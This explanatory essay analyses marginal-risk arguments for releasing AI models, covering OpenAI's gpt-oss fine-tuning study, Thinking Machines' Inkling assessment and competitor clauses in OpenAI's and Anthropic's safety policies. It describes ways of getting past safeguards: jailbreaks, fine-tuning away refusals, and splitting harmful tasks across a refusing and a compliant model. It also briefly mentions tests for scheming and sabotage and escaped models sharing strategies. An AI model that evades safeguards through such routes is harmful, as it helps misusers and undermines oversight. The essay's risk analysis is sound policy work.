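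An attacker can also simply keep trying. OpenAI's main score counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. To estimate the effect of more attempts, the researchers fitted this curve:

*share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *α* reflects how similar the attempts are. An *α* of 1 means the attempts are independent, and a smaller *α* means the model tends to repeat its failures. For example, if *p* is 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63% when they are independent, but only about 10% when *α* is 0.5.

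The researchers estimated from their fit that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

### Below High capability

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after fine-tuning. This is the absolute finding, because it concerns the level of the model's ability and not its lead over rivals. (The threshold's own baseline, the tools of 2021, stays put when a rival releases a new model.)

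The finding on marginal risk covers only biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. In cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with o3 and not with other open models, so the case for release there relied on gpt-oss's limited cyber ability.

OpenAI's absolute finding in biology, that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High capability, depends largely on its earlier judgment that o3 was below High. The fine-tuned model was on the whole no better than o3, so it should also be below High if OpenAI was right about o3.

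According to METR, o3 was near the High capability threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A single test may therefore have kept o3 below High capability. One outside reviewer recommended removing ProtocolQA from the criteria because it reflects real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. The finding that o3 is below High capability is somewhat less fragile now because o3 also falls short of the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench.

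### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method before release. METR's role was limited to recommending better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, or additional tests, provided that OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The reviewers initially worked from an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and results from a trial run of the method on o4-mini.

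METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage, which compared how the published paper and an earlier draft covered capability thresholds. METR said the approval process did not change its conclusions.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Some led to improvements. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, then retested all the models. It also added training on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts.

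According to METR, the model card indicates that OpenAI adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. According to the card, which counts all reviewers' recommendations together, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The remaining one asked for clear criteria for High capability and a justification of them. OpenAI had said it made its decision through a holistic process that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

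A holistic judgement is defensible, because no set of tests captures everything that matters. But without the criteria, outsiders cannot check the finding that gpt-oss was below High capability. They can see that it generally scored below o3, but not how far either model was from that threshold.

### Rivals without fine-tuning

The finding on marginal risk depends on a comparison that treated the models differently. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models, and in its own tests it gave the rivals no browser. When the rivals refused to answer, the researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this approach underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities, so the comparison overstates the gap between them and gpt-oss.

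With its refusals removed but no browser or extra biology training, gpt-oss was tested in roughly the same condition as the rival models. It trailed the best of them by 7.6 points on tacit knowledge, 14.3 on the long-form questions and 1.3 on ProtocolQA, and led only on TroubleshootingBench, by 5.3 points.

The browser and extra training raised gpt-oss's scores by 2 to 9 points, depending on the test. If DeepSeek R1 gained the same amounts, it would overtake the fine-tuned gpt-oss on every test except TroubleshootingBench. R1 might gain more or less, and a fair comparison would require OpenAI to fine-tune every rival model, which it said it lacked the capacity to do.

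For a decision about release, this error is on the cautious side, because it makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it probably was. But it may also have led the study to understate the danger from open models already in circulation. If R1 could reach the level of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, someone who wanted to misuse R1 could get the same capability from it.

The unequal treatment doesn't explain the result on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was ahead even as released, without browsing or fine-tuning. The best open rival scored 18 points below the expert figure, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss closed about two-fifths of that gap. thezvi thought one of OpenAI's charts showed "a potentially substantial jump", though other tests showed less. Four extra correct answers aren't enough for me to call the marginal-risk finding wrong, but this result fits it least well.

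### o3 as a stand-in for existing help

OpenAI used o3 in the absolute finding as a level of ability it had judged to be below the threshold, and in the marginal comparison as a stand-in for help that misusers could already get. The public had no access to the version in the table, from which OpenAI had removed the refusals. Wallace and colleagues used that version as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the ordinary o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

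The absolute finding holds whether or not o3's safeguards work, but o3 should count toward the baseline for marginal risk only to the extent that attackers can get past those safeguards. If they always can, gpt-oss adds nothing on the four internal tests, because o3 scores higher on all of them.

Suppose instead that a misuser gets past o3's safeguards on a share *q* of tasks and uses DeepSeek R1 for the rest. On ProtocolQA, the baseline is then:

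*baseline score = 39.2q + 23.8(1 − q) = 23.8 + 15.4q*

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 28.2, so it improves on this baseline if *q* is below about 29%. On TroubleshootingBench, the threshold is about 53%. Whether gpt-oss added anything therefore depends on how often o3's safeguards failed, which these tests did not measure.

An outside reviewer suggested counting every refusal by a closed model as a zero and then measuring how far an open model could fill the gaps, which would have addressed the problem. OpenAI declined, saying that its closed models already answered the questions in nearly all the tests, apart from the long-form set. This objection was reasonable, but it also shows a limit of the tests. Most of the questions look like ordinary biology, so a model's willingness to answer them is weak evidence of whether it would help somebody who was plainly trying to make a weapon.

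### A baseline that moved during the study

When SecureBio ran its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the most capable open model available. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI added them to its internal comparisons and concluded that they were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

Adding Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to the comparison provided strong evidence that the knowledge in gpt-oss was already available, but no further evidence that its troubleshooting ability was. On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss led R1 by 7 points but Kimi K2 by only 1.1. On the long-form questions, it trailed R1 by 2.9 points and Qwen3 Thinking by 5.3. Its leads on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench didn't change, because R1 remained the best open rival on both.

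OpenAI was right to include them, since people could download them. But the marginal-risk case for release became stronger during the study even though gpt-oss had become no safer. Zhang notes that such comparisons can mislead because they need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. Here the baseline changed even within one developer's assessment.

### The researchers' own cautions

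Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they had, so the absolute finding may understate what the model can do. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. The hacking puzzles included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model had only basic tools, and other researchers had improved results by letting models divide up a task and keep track of their progress. An attacker might also restore some of the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

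The ranking of models changes from test to test, and some margins of error are several percentage points wide. The researchers also judged marginal risk by test scores alone, though they acknowledged that models may differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune and in how often they make things up. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, whereas Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so two models with the same score may not be equally useful to someone who wants to misuse them. The study also tested the models without novices, although the High threshold in biology is about how much a novice gains.

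Wallace and colleagues nevertheless judged the marginal risk to be small, citing the model's ability and its closeness to existing open models. They added that developers of open models should also consider absolute risk, because risk creep could bring open models to High or even Critical capability without any single release adding much risk. They thought even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

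The paper's original abstract said that the results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. However, the study measured only capability, not harm.

### How outsiders judged the study

Several outside commentators approved of the testing, though some of them disliked the release. thezvi wrote that limiting both the model's absolute capability and how far it exceeded other models seemed the right rule for an open release, as long as a different test result would have stopped OpenAI from releasing it. His reservations were that the rule depends on what counts as a "substantial" advance, and that the same process can then repeat with the next model.

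He also collected other reactions. Steven Adler credited OpenAI with fine-tuning the model, seeking useful outside feedback and disclosing which recommendations it had adopted. David Manheim, who opposes open releases of the most advanced models, thought gpt-oss probably wouldn't help bioterrorists much more than the unmonitored models they could already get. By thezvi's account, Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as having High capability. Greenblatt still thought the release made the world safer on balance.

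If Greenblatt's estimate is about right, the absolute finding is probably true, but a one-in-four chance of error is high for a release that nobody can reverse.

thezvi's main objection concerned a different kind of harm. Other developers could train their own models on the output of gpt-oss, including its written-out reasoning, and could work out some of OpenAI's training methods from it. He expected this to help Chinese companies in particular to catch up, and he called the release a huge mistake even if the added risk of direct misuse were zero. His prediction was speculative, but the effect he described belongs in any full estimate of marginal risk. The world in which OpenAI releases gpt-oss also contains whatever models other developers build with its help, and OpenAI's tests covered only gpt-oss itself.

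## When similar capability means similar risk

Releasing a model that does no better than existing ones on tests of dangerous ability adds little harm only if the people who misuse it would otherwise have done about as much harm with something else. Test scores can't establish this because they measure only the models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers the added risk minimal in the most favourable case, where an open model merely repeats capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also warns that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm may follow, since other people can fine-tune the model afterwards.

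Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, considered a company that lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival model. They listed three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same. Misusers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues thought it questionable whether the first two conditions would always hold, and unlikely that misusers would gain nothing from using both models. The same conditions apply to releasing a new model, because that also gives misusers a second source of help.

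### Knowing about the other model

Most people who look for an open model will find the famous ones. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If models this well known already pose a certain danger, a developer can reasonably assume that a determined misuser can find them.

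The assumption is much weaker if the comparison depends on one obscure model, or on an ability that only the developer's own tests have revealed. Williams and colleagues add that a company can change what misusers know. If it removes the safeguards from a popular product, people may discover a kind of help they had not realised was available.

A developer has to guess what share of misusers already know about the alternative, because there is little data. *Open Technical Problems* notes that researchers struggle to track where open models spread, how people use them and what effects they have.

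### The cost of switching

Williams and colleagues think switching to another model is probably easy in most cases, but a lone novice may be unable to set up an open model that a well-funded group could set up easily. Zhang found that developers often leave their assumptions about misusers unstated or state them inconsistently. He proposed that, before testing, developers specify the misuser's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An outsider could then check whether that misuser would be able to switch.

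The misuser's skill also affects how much harm a given model does. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis by threat researchers at the security company Cisco Talos, concluded that skill largely determines how much an attacker gets out of AI. Unskilled attackers could put together malicious projects that technically worked, but they could not improve them much, while skilled attackers built highly effective tools. If this is right, a model that is only easier to use than its rivals would mainly attract people who each do limited damage, though there might be many of them. A model better suited to skilled attackers could add more harm per user, even if its test scores were no higher.

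### Using models together

Two models with the same score may be good at different things. Suppose, in an invented example, that an attack involves ten tasks. An existing model can do tasks 1 to 7 and a new one can do tasks 4 to 10, so each scores seven out of ten and neither can get a misuser through the whole attack. Somebody with both models can do all ten tasks. Comparing the models one against the other gives a difference of zero, but the release has added three tasks to what the misuser can do. The relevant comparison is between sets of models:

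*added capability = best result with the existing models and the new one − best result with the existing models alone*

If the new model could do only the same seven tasks as the old one, this difference would be zero. The condition therefore holds for near-copies but not for models with different strengths, and an overall score doesn't show which kind a new model is.

In an early experiment, reported in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable closed models that refused harmful requests with weaker open models that mostly complied. The closed model did the difficult but harmless part of a task, so its safeguards had nothing malicious to block, and the open model did the easy but harmful part. On 300 test cases of writing deliberately insecure code, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither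 succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

The gain was not always so large. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with help from Claude 3 Opus. The exact rates are rough because Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and questions that a language model had written. All of these models are now far behind the best, but success generally rose with the strength of both partners, so the researchers expected the problem to grow.

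Williams and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that misusers could gain from having two risky models. The experiment only partly supports this claim, because the gain came from combining one model's ability with another's compliance. If two models were equally capable and both complied, they would have to fail at different tasks for having both to be much more useful than having one, and the experiment did not test this. It is stronger evidence about closed models, because it shows that a closed model can add to the risk from existing open models even if nobody breaks its safeguards.

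Misusers combine models in practice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly catching people who appeared to use several. In one case, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the operators of a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research and refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted a group that Anthropic had flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again noted that misusers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

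These cases support both sides. People who use several models can switch between them, so a rival's model is available to them. But they presumably use more than one because it helps. The reports do not measure how much it helped, and Axios noted that OpenAI had mostly seen people use ChatGPT to improve existing tactics rather than create new ones.

Combinations can also involve different kinds of AI. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general coding assistants are lowering the skill needed to adapt specialised biological models. A general model could therefore add biological risk even if it scores no higher than competing models on biology questions.

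### Accidents

A rival's unsafe model is a much weaker excuse for accident risk than for misuse risk. A would-be attacker refused by one model may look for another, but someone in distress who gets sensible advice from a chatbot does not usually look for a worse one.

The accidents Williams and colleagues have in mind include bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and the delusions that people have called "AI psychosis". The number of such harms depends on how many people use models that can cause them. Suppose a company's rival has a chatbot with 10 million users, and it seriously harms 10 in every million each year, or 100 people. The company's own chatbot has 6 million users, and its safeguards keep the rate to 1 in a million, or 6 people. If the company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its chatbot harms 60 people instead of 6, and the total across both companies rises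 from 106 to 160. The company's chatbot is then no worse than its rival's, but 54 more people are seriously harmed each year.

A new release can add less harm if it mostly draws people away from equally risky products, because the extra accidents come from people who had not used such a product before. A developer therefore needs to estimate how many new users it will attract, which capability tests cannot measure. Williams and colleagues suggest that structural risks, which come from the way AI reshapes institutions and incentives, may also grow with wider use.

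### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control event the danger comes from the AI system itself, so a second risky system is a second thing that can go wrong. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models, each with a 1% chance of causing such an event. If the chances are independent, then:

*chance that at least one model causes an event = 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%*

The second model nearly doubles the total risk even though it is no more dangerous than the first. Its marginal risk is 0.99 percentage points, almost all of its absolute risk. With ten such models, the total risk would be about 9.6%.

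If the models' failures were not independent, and one shared flaw made both fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of at least one event would stay at 1%. This is conceivable for models built with similar methods or data, but it is not very comforting, because a failure would then produce two uncontrolled systems at once. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. The combined harm could then exceed the sum of what each would do alone.

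The second model might add less risk if it takes over work from the first and the chance of failure depends on how much work people give a system. The first model would then be less likely to cause a failure, and if the second is safer, the total risk could even drop. But the developer would have to show that the second model actually replaces the first, and an open-weight predecessor stays in circulation.

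### Judging a rival's model from outside

Even if misusers would simply switch to another model, the marginal risk argument holds only if that model is as capable and as poorly protected as the developer believes. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to judge even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model had definitely reached the threshold that required them. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

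A rival's closed model is even harder to judge. If it refuses a question, the tester cannot easily tell whether it could have answered. A high refusal rate limited SecureBio's analysis of one pre-release model, which matched leading models on one test only after a correction for how often each refused. Companies sometimes collaborate on evaluations, which can help, but a developer cannot count on a rival's cooperation.

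Open-weight models are easier to test, though the results still need interpretation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind the best models at cyberattacks, partly by having them attack simulated computer networks. Those networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Two models that perform equally well in these tests might perform very differently against a well-defended company.

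Safeguards are also hard to compare. A company may keep some of them secret, and testers may not see the effects of others in a model's behavior. Different techniques can give the same level of protection, so a rival that lacks a particular safeguard is not necessarily less safe. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards.

These errors do not necessarily cancel out. A developer that overestimates a rival's capability, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, will think its own release is less harmful than it is. Williams and colleagues expect bias and competitive pressure to lead developers to make this mistake. The gpt-oss study made the opposite error by testing rivals less thoroughly, but its developer was comparing capabilities with open models it could run itself.

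Chance adds to the uncertainty. Suppose two models each answer 50 out of 100 questions correctly. If the chance errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 points in one model's favour to 14 points in the other's. Equal scores therefore don't show that the models are equally capable. To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, the developer would need about 770 questions, though usually fewer if both models answer the same ones. Wallace and colleagues used tests of the smaller size when they described gpt-oss as at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology.

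A difference too small to measure can still matter if an attack has many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and one failure ruins the attack, the attack succeeds 35% of the time. At 93% per step, it succeeds 48% of the time, so a three-point gain on a test of single steps raises the attack's success rate by more than a third. An attacker who can retry failed steps would gain less. An attacker held back by something the model can't help with, such as manual laboratory skill, might gain nothing even from a much better model.

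David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Tests are slightly more useful for comparing models. A developer can decide in advance the largest difference it would accept, then run enough tests to rule out anything larger. That would support a claim that two models are similar in the tested abilities, which a finding of "no significant difference" alone does not.

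### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

After an assessment that dealt with some of these objections, Thinking Machines released two open-weight models in July 2026: Inkling, its first AI model, on 15 July and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was focusing on models that customers can adapt, rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

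Since neither model was among the most capable, Thinking Machines Lab mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It said a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether the models' accessibility, customisability or multimodality (taking in images and sound as well as text) could make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use.

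Thinking Machines' internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and its practical use in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst an attacker could do. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that some tests used versions of the model with refusals suppressed.

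Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and risks to children. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated.

Both models performed similarly to other open-weight models in every area of the internal tests. In the loss-of-control tests, the company found Inkling materially less capable than leading public models. The company concluded from the internal, outside and fine-tuning results together that release was unlikely to add material risk.

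The two models show why accessibility should be considered separately. The figures below come from Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) and the card for the larger model.

| | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 975 billion | 276 billion |
| Graphics memory needed for the compressed version | 600 GB | 180 GB |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 77.6% | 80.2% |
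| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9% | 20.6% |

The smaller model is slightly better at software and science questions, and its compressed version can run on a single top-end Nvidia chip, while the larger one needs at least four. A developer that compared only those two scores would miss that the smaller model is much cheaper to run. The larger model is clearly better at factual questions, which could matter to a misuser who depends on obscure knowledge.

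The published comparisons support the company's conclusion about accessibility fairly well. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of nearly the same size as Inkling-Small, has the same overall score on one broad index of ability. Other open models could also already process images and audio. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Inkling on images, and MiMo V2.5 scored somewhat lower on audio. But the company's tests of harmful images and audio mainly measure whether a model responds safely, and don't measure how much a misuser would gain from, for instance, sending it photographs of a failed experiment.

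The loss-of-control finding is also a good answer to the critics because it is based on what Inkling cannot do, and so does not depend on the assumption that a second risky system adds little risk.

The treatment of accidents is less convincing. Thinking Machines acknowledged that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play. It described this as consistent with any open-weight model and recommended that developers who build on Inkling add their own filters. Filters may well help, but Inkling's new users are still exposed to this weakness even if other models share it. The outside tests on vulnerable users were sensible because they measured this kind of harm directly.

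Thinking Machines did not name combined use among its additional factors. Axios reported that the company used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. A model that has learned partly from another may share some of its gaps, so Inkling may have added less risk from combined use than an unrelated model would have. This is only a guess, but testing Inkling and existing models together could check it.

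The model card also gives little evidence for the central comparison. It includes scores for how often Inkling and its rivals handled harmful requests safely. On one such test, FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78%, and the open rivals scored between 36% and 77.6%. But anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. For the dangerous abilities that would remain, the card reports the company's conclusion without scores or margins of error, so readers can't tell how large a difference the tests could have missed.

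## Company policies that let a rival's release lower safeguards

A competitor clause is a provision in a developer's safety policy that lets the developer weaken safeguards because of what another developer has released. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly measured their own risk against competitors' models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for this.

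The practice is unusual outside AI. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### How OpenAI's clause works

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025 under the heading "Marginal risk". It works like this:

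1. Another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in an area that OpenAI tracks, such as biology, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. OpenAI assesses whether relaxing its own safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If it would, the safeguards stay.
4. If not, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but must keep them more protective than the other developer's.
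5. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and shares information to support its claim that it is still the more protective of the two.

Much of this is sensible. A rival's carelessness about biology is no reason for OpenAI to relax its safeguards in cybersecurity, and a public announcement gives outsiders a chance to object. The burden of proof also rightly falls on OpenAI, which can't use the clause unless it can establish how well the rival has protected its model.

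But OpenAI sets no figure for a "meaningful" increase. In the earlier hypothetical example, dropping safeguards that stopped thirty-six of forty criminals raised total expected harm from $101 million to $110 million a year. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a 9% increase is meaningful when the harm is this large.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival does little to limit harm if the rival's model has open weights, because anyone can train away that model's refusals. Suppose the company in the example weakens its safeguards until they stop only four of the forty. It has kept its promise, since the rival stops nobody, but total expected harm is now $109 million. The company has given up $8 million of the $9 million of protection.

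The clause covers more than misuse. It also applies to the safeguards OpenAI's framework requires against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative. A rival's badly controlled system doesn't make OpenAI's own system safer, so the ban on meaningful increases in risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing these safeguards, but the company doesn't say so explicitly. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

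Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, its Safety Advisory Group must judge whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. One listed factor in that judgement is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, including any public evidence of their safeguards. The conditions of the competitor clause don't apply here. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because rivals have weak ones, without OpenAI formally adjusting a requirement or having to announce the change. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight the group gives this factor, but it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

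Fortune (2025) reported that the competitor clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, makes a more basic complaint. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the commentary calls "super vague", with no indication of how much assurance would be enough. Outsiders who don't know what the standard is will struggle to tell whether OpenAI has lowered it.

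OpenAI did not need the clause to release gpt-oss because it had judged the model to be below High capability, so there were no High-level safeguards to relax. The clause applies to the more dangerous models above that threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the company has since begun to rewrite the framework.

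### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a very narrow exception that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with government authorities. One example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, in a case where AI would help to stop it. The reason for loosening restrictions was that a stronger Anthropic model might help defend the world against the recklessly developed one, whereas a marginal risk argument is that an extra dangerous model would make little difference.

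Anthropic added the marginal risk argument to its policy in October 2024. Under the new wording, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic "would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation. The clause remained in the May 2025 version.

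This was looser than OpenAI's clause in some ways. Anthropic did not promise to confirm the facts rigorously or to stay more protective than the rival, and the rival only had to be on its way to the threshold. But Anthropic did promise to acknowledge the total risk and argue for regulation, which OpenAI has never promised. The acknowledgement is useful because a company that defends itself by pointing to a small marginal risk has little other reason to tell the public that the total risk is large.

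Many people did not realise that Anthropic's commitments were conditional. The condition was in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The opening page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the later rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but he conceded that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. One commenter on the post complained that Anthropic employees had not described the policy as open to revision in conversation over the previous few years. The commenter had no complaint about Karnofsky's own earlier writing,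 which openly recommended "escape clauses" for voluntary commitments.

### The rewrite of February 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the promise to make such a case.

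Version 3.0 also divided Anthropic's safety measures into those it would take whatever other companies did and those it recommended to the whole industry, and the current version, 3.4, keeps this division. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, regardless of what competitors do. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls and security measures.

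The division between Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations to the industry matters more for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically, and log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats. Its recommendation to the industry is much stricter. Developers should make a strong argument that their AI would not make even users backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security good enough to stop states from stealing the model. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally.

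According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy promised strong future safeguards but let the company lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if other companies strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The policy no longer needs an explicit clause for lowering safeguards, because it does not promise the stronger ones.

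The rewrite weakened promises about future models, including the promise of stronger security against theft by states. Williams and Freund emphasise that it did not weaken the protections already in place.

Anthropic has since made several smaller revisions. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and appears to have still been current in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than the company's August risk report.

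### What Anthropic promises about competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
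| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

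The table has no row for the case where competitors are close behind and at least one of them is unsafe, which is roughly the case the old footnote covered. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where the appendix doesn't require one.

The appendix also reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's clause. OpenAI needs evidence that a rival is unsafe before it can lower its safeguards, while Anthropic must match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that every relevant rival is safe. The difference is large because outsiders find it hard to judge a rival's safeguards, and that uncertainty keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but releases Anthropic from a duty to delay. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its best judgement.

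The word "every" makes the condition even harder to meet, because one secretive or careless company is enough to remove the obligation. If there are four relevant competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being both safe and able to demonstrate it, the chance that all four will manage it is only 41% (0.8⁴).

A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations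 leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

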